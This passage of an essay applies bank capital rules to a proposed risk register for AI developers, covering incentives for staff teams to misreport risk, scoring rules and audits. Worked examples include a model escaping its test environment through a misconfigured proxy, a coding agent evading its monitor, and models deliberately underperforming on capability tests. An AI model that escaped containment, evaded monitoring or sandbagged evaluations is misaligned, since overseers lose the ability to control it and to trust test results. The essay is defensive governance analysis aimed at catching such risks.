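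The United States has proposed a different approach. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), large banks could no longer use their own models to set capital for loans, but they could still use them for trading risk. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) points out that for trading risk the standard calculation would be a cap instead of a floor, so it would not limit how far a low estimate could reduce a bank's required capital. If the standard calculation required $10 billion, a bank whose model required $6 billion would need $6 billion, and a bank whose model required $13 billion would need $10 billion.

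Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposals, warned of an international "race to the bottom". The proposals would still raise risk-weighted assets for trading by about 20%, so dropping the floor doesn't by itself mean that banks need less capital for trading. On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

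Jones Day explains that the agencies kept models for trading because trading produces frequent data, which makes the models easier to calibrate. An AI developer's estimate of breach risk is more like a loan model, or even harder to calibrate, which is a reason to give it less weight.

The European debate also shows how competition can weaken a floor. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) says that delays and deviations elsewhere have raised concerns about whether EU banks can compete. AI developers face the same pressure, and Anthropic's promises to delay development already depend on what its rivals do.

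### What blunt limits cost

A limit that ignores risk is as strict on a safe activity as on a dangerous one. Under a 3% leverage ratio, a bank needs €3 of capital to hold either €100 of government bonds or €100 of loans to struggling companies, but the loans pay more interest.

The bank with €200 billion of assets needs €6 billion of capital under the leverage ratio, but only €4.8 billion under its models. If it sold €15 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and made €15 billion of ordinary company loans with a weight of 100%, it would still need only €6 billion under these two rules. The output floor would account for part of the added risk, because the bank's total under the standard risk weights would rise to €115 billion and the requirement to about €6.7 billion. Regulators use several limits together partly because each misses different risks.

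American regulators recently eased a leverage requirement for the largest banks. In October 2026 Bowman said banks were using the extra room to hold more US government debt (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). This fits the complaint that the old limit discouraged safe holdings, though Bowman was defending her own agency's policy and banks also buy government debt for other reasons.

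Behn, Haselmann and Vig, who studied the German loans, accept that flat rules distort lending, but they conclude in a research brief for the Cato Institute that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. They add that the model-based rules favoured the large banks that could afford to build models, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Their comparison of loans to the same company under both systems is good reason to distrust the models, but anyone arguing for simpler rules also has to account for the lending that flat rules distort.

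### A guaranteed minimum for safety

An AI developer could copy the output floor by guaranteeing a minimum of safeguards for every frontier training run. Suppose the training team gives up 40 units for safeguards whatever it reports, and 100 in total if it reports a risk of 3% or more. Falsely reporting a lower risk then gains the team 60 units instead of 100. If the largest penalty is losing its next allocation, now 460 units, audits have to catch about 12% of lies to deter lying, instead of 17%.

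The minimum also limits the damage when a false report succeeds. If the first 40 units of safeguards remove half of the risk, a team that hides a 6% risk leaves the developer with a 3% risk. This protection works whether the estimate was wrong because of a lie, self-serving judgement or honest error. Unlike most other remedies, the minimum helps with both teams, because it also gives a safety team less reason to exaggerate when only 60 of the 100 units depend on what that team reports.

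But only half of Blum's argument applies here. A supervisor can take the capital a bank holds, whereas a developer can't take back compute that a team has already used on safeguards. The developer would have more to confiscate only if it held back part of the team's allocation and released it after the audits.

OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for safety work was a poorly designed minimum because it had no yearly schedule and no figures that outsiders could check. A better minimum would be a share of the compute the company uses each quarter. Somebody outside the teams would also have to decide what counts as safety work, or managers would meet the minimum by relabelling ordinary product testing.

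A developer can also require particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability, regardless of the estimated chance of a breach. For instance, every model that scores above 60% on an agreed hacking test might have to run under full monitoring. The team could still make the model look weaker than it is by testing it half-heartedly, but another team can repeat a test more easily than it can check an estimate that the chance of a breach is 2%. If all new models eventually score above 60%, the rule will apply to all of them. OpenAI's High rating works partly like this, except that the rating depends on a "holistic judgment".

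Input floors would suit the three-part formula in Anthropic's August risk report. If a developer required teams to assume that safeguards fail to prevent at least 10% of harm, a team that thought its safeguards were nearly perfect and wanted to enter 2% would have to enter 10% instead, making its estimate five times as high. The team could still choose a convenient figure for the probability.

These limits would have blind spots, as the leverage ratio does. A small research model that could barely hack anything would lose 40 units for little benefit. If the safeguards start at 60%, a team may stop training at 59% and make up the difference by running many copies of the model with better tools. The developer would have to revise the limits as it found such gaps, preferably on fixed dates so that no team could lobby for a change during its own training run.

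### A cost that rises smoothly

The 3% threshold makes a report of 2.9% worth 100 units more than a report of 3%. American regulators have a similar problem with the extra capital they require from the largest banks, because the requirement rises in steps as a bank becomes more important to the financial system. The Federal Reserve proposes to shrink the steps from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. It would also base some measurements on averages over the year instead of year-end figures, so that banks gain less by looking smaller for a few days in December.

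The developer could go further and remove the steps. Suppose the team gives up about 16.7 units for every percentage point it reports, so that an honest 6% still costs it 100 units. Suppose also that the developer scores the report against an outside panel's estimate, using the quadratic rule with a penalty rate of 50,000, and that the team expects the panel to share its belief, *p*. If the team reports *r*, it expects to lose

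1,667*r* + 50,000(*r* − *p*)²

Shading the report a little saves compute at a steady rate, while the penalty starts near zero and then grows faster and faster. The team does best where the two balance, at

*r* = *p* − 1,667 / (2 × 50,000)

which is about 1.7 percentage points below what it believes. The table compares this with the old threshold under the same scoring. The last two columns give the compute that should have gone to safeguards under each rule but didn't.

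| Team's belief | Report, 3% threshold | Report, smooth cost | Units withheld, threshold | Units withheld, smooth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.3% | 0 | 28 |
| 4% | just under 3% | 2.3% | 100 | 28 |
| 6% | just under 3% | 4.3% | 100 | 28 |
| 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 0 | 28 |

The team with a 6% risk now reports a figure much closer to the truth, and the largest amount withheld falls from 100 units to 28. But every team now understates its risk, including the two that had been honest, and the team with a 4% risk reports slightly less than before. Doubling the penalty rate would halve the bias, but no finite rate would remove it. With no penalty, every team would report zero. Making the amount withheld rise smoothly with the reported risk therefore makes a check on the estimate more effective, but it can't replace the check.

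It works better together with a guaranteed minimum. If the team always gives up at least 40 units, and the amount rises steadily to 100 units at a report of 6%, the team loses only 10 units for each percentage point it reports. The bias falls to one percentage point and the amount withheld to 10 units.

The remaining bias is also easier to correct. Under the threshold, a manager who sees 2.9% can't tell whether the team believes 3% or 6%. Under the original smooth penalty, every team that believes more than 1.7% underreports by the same amount, so the developer could add 1.7 points to each report before setting the safeguards. As long as the developer still bases the penalty on the original report, teams have no reason to underreport further, because the correction doesn't change the penalty for reporting another percentage point. This relies on the strong assumptions that every team values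 compute equally and has no scruples about underreporting. A team that reported its true belief would get too many safeguards.

Some safeguards also can't be applied by degrees. A developer can review 10% or 40% of a model's transcripts, but it can't half-seal a test environment or partly halt training. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a company obeyed a fixed threshold than whether it kept up with a requirement that rises gradually. Requirements that rise with the risk estimate are therefore best for monitoring and other work that grows with compute, and fixed requirements are best for safeguards that are useless unless complete.

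### Reading silence as the worst case

A developer can also change what happens when a team offers no evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers with good products will prove their quality if buyers assume the worst about sellers who stay silent. The argument applies only to evidence that a team can withhold but can't fake, not to claims that no one can verify.

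Suppose six teams have risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, and each has test results that prove its figure. Higher risks bring more safeguards, so every team wants to look safe. If the manager assumed that a silent team had the average risk of 3.5%, the three safest teams would show their results. The average among the silent teams would then be 5%, so the team with 4% would show its results too. That would raise the average to 5.5%, so the team with 5% would do the same. Only the team with 6% would stay silent, and the manager could infer its risk from that.

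The manager doesn't need scores or fines for this, just the ability to check evidence and the resolve to assume the worst when evidence is missing. The rule also gives teams a reason to investigate. In the earlier example, a team avoided an extra containment test because it had a 40% chance of getting a bad result and losing 100 units. If a missing result counts as a bad one, the team loses the 100 units if it skips the test and has a 60% chance of keeping them if it runs it.

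This fails when some teams have no test results to report. Suppose that is true of half the teams at each level of risk, and the manager judges silent teams by their average. That average settles at 4%, so teams whose tests show a 5% or 6% risk can withhold the results and be treated as a 4% risk. The manager can still treat every silent team as a 6% risk, but then some teams with a 1% risk will have to adopt safeguards they don't need.

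Selected evidence is harder to deal with than silence because the team does submit results, and they are genuine. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. A team that runs five independent versions of the test and shows only the best result has an 83% chance of clearing the model. The manager can't count the missing results as failures without knowing how many tests the team ran, so the developer needs automatic logs of test runs or a list of tests fixed beforehand.

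For some risks, no convincing evidence exists. A weak model's failure on a hard test is good evidence that it lacks an ability, but once models pass the tests, the developer has to argue that they won't use the ability or that safeguards will hold. A strict burden of proof then means treating every capable model as the worst case, so the safest team can't distinguish itself from the others. Managers who don't want to stop everything will be tempted to accept weaker evidence. Anthropic had run into this difficulty by February 2026, when it described its grounds for ruling out an earlier threshold as more subjective than it would like.

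OpenAI nearly applied the worst-case rule when it treated Astra as Critical because it "could not rule out" that level of cyber capability. But OpenAI has only sometimes counted doubt against a model, so a team with weak evidence can hope for leniency. OpenAI also decided for itself whether the evidence ruled out the danger, whereas in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory a sceptical buyer judges the seller's evidence.

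The same burden of proof could apply to ending a halt, so that safeguards count as inadequate until tests show otherwise. This rule would bind OpenAI only if it named the tests before seeing the results and let someone with no stake in the launch decide whether the model had passed.

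## A risk register for an AI developer, worked through

A developer could combine a guaranteed minimum of safeguards, a blind panel, scored forecasts and random audits in one register. The design below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole, and its charges, dates and working hours are invented starting points.

The register's main rule is that a team's own estimate may reduce its compute but may never increase it or prevent a cut. A panel with no stake in the decision makes the estimate that determines the safeguards. A training team's estimate replaces the panel's only if it is higher. If a safety team would receive the compute, its own estimate doesn't affect the amount.

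### Probabilities instead of a grid

Many organisations would start with a risk matrix, a grid that turns grades for likelihood and severity into a colour or a priority. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a related method, in which a developer scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe. If each grade runs from 1 to 4, a rare catastrophe that nobody would notice scores 16, the same as a frequent, fairly mild problem that is fairly easy to spot.

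Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank a small risk above a large one. Suppose a matrix rates a risk red only if its probability is at least 5% and the loss would be at least 1,000 units. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 units is then red, while a 4% chance of losing 10,000 units is only amber, even though its average loss is eight times as large (400 units compared with 50). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which the matrix from a military standard misranks the risks of leaking fuel in the same way.

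Risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe, which is roughly the pattern an AI developer faces. They also give teams more temptation to shade their estimates, because every line in the grid is a threshold.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. That seems a fair use as long as nobody's budget depends on the result. But Cox argues that the categories can't be used to divide resources effectively, and dividing resources is a large part of what a developer wants from its register.

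Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, particularly when managers use them to allocate resources. Each estimate in the register therefore includes a range as well as a central figure.

### The fields

The table gives the fields and what the training team with 500 units of compute enters for the second quarter of 2027.

| Field | The training team's entry |
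|---|---|
| Event and deadline | Between 1 April and 30 June 2027, a model under the team's control runs code on a system outside its assigned environment without staff approval |
| Who judges the outcome | Security staff, from network logs |
| Probability and range | 6% without a sealed environment (range 3% to 10%), 1% with one (range 0.3% to 2%) |
| Evidence | Five containment tests, one of them failed, and the strongest argument against the estimate |
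| Method and its history | Version 3, fixed on 1 March, with the date and reason for every earlier change |
| Declared stake | 60 units of compute, a launch date and two managers' bonuses |
| Second estimate | The panel's median, filed before the panel sees the team's figure |
| Decision | What was decided, on which figure, when and by whom |
| Dated questions | Near misses by 30 June, a repeat of the failed test by 15 May, a later reviewer's figure by 31 July |

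The range needs a meaning that somebody can check. For example, the team could choose a range that it expects to contain the later reviewer's figure four times out of five. Over 20 entries, about 16 of the reviewers' figures should then fall inside the teams' ranges. If only eight do, the teams are too sure of themselves.

A test score isn't enough evidence for a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises current thresholds because they measure whether a model has an ability instead of how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. The team therefore has to explain how it got from one failed test out of five to 6%. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that risk reports give the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and explain any missing evidence, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

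Whenever a team changes how it reaches an estimate, it must record a version number, a date and a reason in the register's method history. This rule follows the EU's code of practice, in which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a changelog with the same details whenever a developer updates its safety framework.

### Who challenges the estimate

US bank regulators call part of the panel's job "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a bank's model by people who can get it changed. In its 2011 letter SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The regulators replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

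That description no longer mentions incentives, although under the new guidance banks should still watch for misaligned incentives between the people who build a model and those who validate it. The older wording suits an AI developer better, because a reviewer can be expert, independent and senior and still have no reason to spend a week looking for a fault. The developer should score panel members against the later review too, and pay them a small amount for accuracy, with no prize for coming first.

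Under the new guidance, banks should also consider their models together, because several may depend on the same assumption. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, banks should compare that judgement with outcomes. Internal auditors check whether these practices work, generally without repeating them.

AI developers can borrow all this only by analogy. The guidance isn't enforceable, even for banks, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. It recalls that Enron had a risk committee, and suggests that a bank should be able to name the person,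 not the committee, accountable for each AI agent. The register's decision field names a person for the same reason.

An embedded evaluator with the access that Charnock and colleagues recommend would make a good panel member or later reviewer, but shouldn't be both.

### Which entries can affect a budget

| Kind of entry | Scored against | What auditors check | Effect on a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
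| Near misses and test results | What happens by the deadline | A sample of the counts | None |
| Serious breaches | A later reviewer's figure | One in five of the reports that favour their authors, drawn by lot | Through the panel's figure, or a training team's higher one |
| Catastrophes, such as help with a weapon that kills thousands | Nothing | Whether the team ran the agreed tests and kept every result | None |
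| Confidential reports and half-formed worries | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Forecasts of near misses don't affect a team's budget, so teams have little reason to skew them, and a small penalty for inaccuracy is enough. Nobody can test an estimated probability of catastrophe, so relying on one would mostly encourage lobbying. Developers should instead require fixed safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

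The developer also can't reduce the safeguards based on an entry that has only one estimate, or a verbal rating instead of a probability. It applies them in full until it has a second estimate.

### The training team's quarter

On 1 March the risk office, whose staff own none of the risks, fixes the wording of the event, the method and the five tests. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk management before the final training run begins, partly because commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches. The guaranteed 40 units already cover monitoring, and the remaining decision is whether to spend another 60 on sealing the test environment. A half-sealed environment would be nearly useless, so a threshold at 3% makes more sense than a gradual scale.

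By 19 March the team has run its tests. In one, the model reached an outside server through a misconfigured proxy, a machine that relays network traffic. The team files its estimate of 6% on 22 March. The panel, which has its own access to the logs, files on the same day, before anyone opens either figure. Its three members put the risk without a seal at 2%, 4% and 5%, a median of 4%. Two days later the head of research signs the decision to seal the environment, and the team has 400 units left.

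The team lost nothing by reporting honestly, because the panel's figure was above 3% anyway. If the panel had missed the proxy, the team would have lost 60 units. Suppose that, before filing, the team saw a 30% chance that the panel would miss it. Reporting just under 3% would have saved the team 18 units on average. But a later reviewer also estimates the risk, and the developer charges the team 50,000 times the squared difference between the two figures. If the team expects the reviewer to agree with its 6%, it expects to lose 48 units by reporting 2.9%.

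This margin depends on a good reviewer. If the team expects the reviewer to have the same 30% chance of missing the fault and saying 2%, lying loses the team only about 18 units more than the best report would, so the lie roughly breaks even. Audits then have to deter the team, and an auditor who drew the entry would find the failed test in the automatic logs. A team that believes the risk is 4% is harder to deter, since it would lose only 6 units by reporting 2.9%. But a lie so close to the threshold also does less harm.

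Security staff count near misses during the quarter, and the team gave a 30% chance of at least one. Sealing shouldn't change that chance much, because it blocks connections but doesn't prevent attempts. The team also gave an 80% chance that colleagues who repeated the failed test would find the same route out. On these questions the charge is only 20 times the squared error. One near miss occurs, so the team is charged 9.8 units. The repeat test finds the route, which adds a charge of 0.8.

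The quarter ends without a breach, which is almost no evidence of whether 6% was right. By 31 July a reviewer who has read the logs but neither estimate puts the risk without a seal at 5%. The team is charged 5 units as a result, which brings its total charges to 15.6. Every team gets a fixed credit of 12 units, about what an honest team should expect to lose, so this team has a net loss of 3.6 units. If it had entered 2%, it would still have lost the 60 units for the seal, and its charge after the review would have been 45 units instead of 5.

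### A safety team that wants more compute

In the same quarter, a safety team that runs the monitor on an internal coding agent estimates the chance that the agent will switch off or evade it. The team already has its guaranteed 40 units and would receive 60 more if the risk were 3% or higher. It believes the risk is 1% but enters 4%. It truthfully declares its stake, which includes an engineer it hopes to hire.

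The team's own estimate doesn't decide whether it gets the compute, so the team has to persuade the panel. It sends 12 alarming transcripts, all genuine, from the 4,000 it has read. The panel draws 200 transcripts at random, finds one alarming, and files estimates of 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The median is below the 3% threshold, so the team doesn't get the 60 units of compute.

When two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, the team can appeal with new evidence and the panel has to answer in writing. In this case the panel revises its estimate to 2%. The register keeps both of the panel's figures and the team's 4%, which the board can see. Safety teams are sometimes right when nobody else is, and deleting rejected estimates would hide those cases.

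One of the dated questions tests the team's pessimism. By 15 May, another group will plant 200 forbidden actions in a closed copy of the system and count how many the monitor misses. The safety team privately expects it to miss about 5%. If the team forecasts 20% to support its 4% risk estimate, the actual result of 11 misses (5.5%) will contradict it. If it forecasts 5%, the panel can ask why a monitor that catches 95% of forbidden actions leaves a 4% risk. In July the later reviewer puts the risk at 1%, so the team loses 45 units for exaggerating.

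That charge shouldn't reduce the team's safeguards. It could instead reduce the team's compute for exploratory research, or its managers' bonuses. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies* says bankers' bonuses should balance risk and reward and be compatible with effective controls. A bonus for enlarging the safety budget would fail that test for the same reason as a bonus for launching early.

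The team can't lower the safeguards by reporting a low figure either. A safety team's low estimate may reflect internal pressure rather than its sincere view, even though reporting it means giving up compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet deployment dates.

The weak point is that the panel may wrongly agree with the team. The developer would then spend the 60 units on extra safeguards. There would be few breaches whether or not the safeguards were needed, so only the later review could show that the money was wasted.

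### How a team could get round the register

The training team could split its 6% risk into three entries, one for each route out of the test environment, each with a 2% risk and so below the 3% threshold. To prevent this, the developer should apply the threshold to the chance of a breach by any route. That chance could be as low as 2%, if one fault opens all three routes, or as high as 6%, if breaches by two routes never occur together, so the panel has to estimate it directly. A safety team could do the reverse and combine many trivial risks into one entry that passes the threshold.

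Splitting risk across teams is harder to stop. Three teams with a 2% risk each may stay below their thresholds while the company's total is near 6%. Campos and colleagues propose that the company divide its risk tolerance among capabilities, like a budget. This would limit the total, but teams would compete for shares. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often include no method for adding up different risks.

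Narrowing the event is a subtler way to lower the estimate. If the entry covers only connections that last over an hour, and a third of breaches last that long, the team can honestly report 2%. The risk office should control the wording and keep it the same from quarter to quarter. It should also keep a broad entry for any other incident the head of security would call serious. People may disagree about what "serious" means, but a vague entry is better than none for events nobody has foreseen. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a register for AI agents, suggests keeping only risks supported by research or industry case studies. This would prevent clutter, but it could exclude the first incident of any new kind.

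A team can also gain by filing late, so the developer can withhold compute for a run until both estimates are in. For changes during the quarter, Maheshwari and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days if a change undermines the previous safety case, and quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. Fourteen days is about 15% of a quarter, so a team that waited until the last day would keep about 9 of the 60 units. Backdating the deduction for the safeguards to the date of the change would remove that gain. But it is often impossible to establish when a team went from suspecting a problem to knowing about it, and a team that wants to delay can put off the test that would settle the question.

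Judging by the banks' record, a team is most likely to game its estimate by shopping for a favourable method. If three defensible methods would have given the training team 2%, 4% and 6%, fixing the method on 1 March stops it from choosing among them after seeing the results. If the team wants to change methods later, it should report the old and new figures side by side for two quarters, and the panel should be free to use its own method. Such a rule would have made it harder for JPMorgan to present its new model as a routine improvement. An experienced team can still guess in advance which method will give it a favourable estimate, though, and panel members from the same field may have learned the same convenient methods.

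A team can understate a risk without saying anything false if its tests are weak. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than it would have in real use. If a model can escape in 10% of attempts, a team that tries once has a 90% chance of seeing no escape, while a team that tries 20 times has a 12% chance. The entry should therefore set a minimum number of attempts. Campos and colleagues go further and want tests to establish an upper bound on what the model can do, using protocols that outsiders have vetted and at least as much effort as a real attacker would make.

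Even thorough tests can miss something, especially if a model deliberately underperforms. Outside reviewers found important gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) attributes these gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. The EU code calls for a safety margin to cover such uncertainty, for instance by applying the 3% threshold once an estimate reaches 2%. This helps when gaps are unintentional, but a team that tests badly on purpose can aim for an estimate below 2%.

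Finally, somebody may move the threshold. No one with a run awaiting a decision should have a say in changing it, and a change should take effect only after two quarters. The EU code gives outsiders another way to notice a change, because developers that sign it estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If a company forecasts that it will reach the next tier in the autumn and rewrites that tier in August, outsiders will at least question the timing. The two-quarter delay also holds up good changes, and a register can't stop a board that is determined to raise the threshold.

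### Working hours and missing records

Suppose 12 teams keep four entries each. If each entry takes its team 16 hours, the panel 18, the later reviewer 10 and the risk office 4, the register takes about 2,300 hours a quarter, or the full-time work of four or five people. If only one entry per team gets the full treatment and the others get four hours each, the total falls to 720 hours.

Without such limits, some small banks put their models through full validation every year regardless of risk, because they had read "some fixed interval" in the old guidance as a year (OCC, 2025). The EU code and Maheshwari and colleagues both let developers reuse recent assessments that are still valid. The risk office should decide which entries get the short treatment, because a team would have a reason to call its worst entry minor.

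A more serious drawback is that people may stop writing things down. An engineer who knows that an auditor or a court might read the message "this looks closer to 10%" can say it in a corridor instead. The register would then show fewer concerns, even though the developer knew less about its risks. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also notes that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident, so developers need to record it beforehand. Automatic logs of test runs and model actions help because they don't depend on anybody's willingness to write things down.

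For everything else, the developer should punish people for hiding results, but never for a wrong estimate or a blunt message. Auditors could start with the logs, the test list and the method's history, and read private messages only if those contradict the entry. They would miss some of the best evidence of lying, but this is probably worth it because staff would soon write little down if auditors read everything.

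To detect underreporting, the developer could also start collecting half-formed worries several months before the register affects any budget, and count how many each team files. If the number drops sharply once compute depends on the estimates, the most likely explanation is that people have become more careful about what they put in writing.
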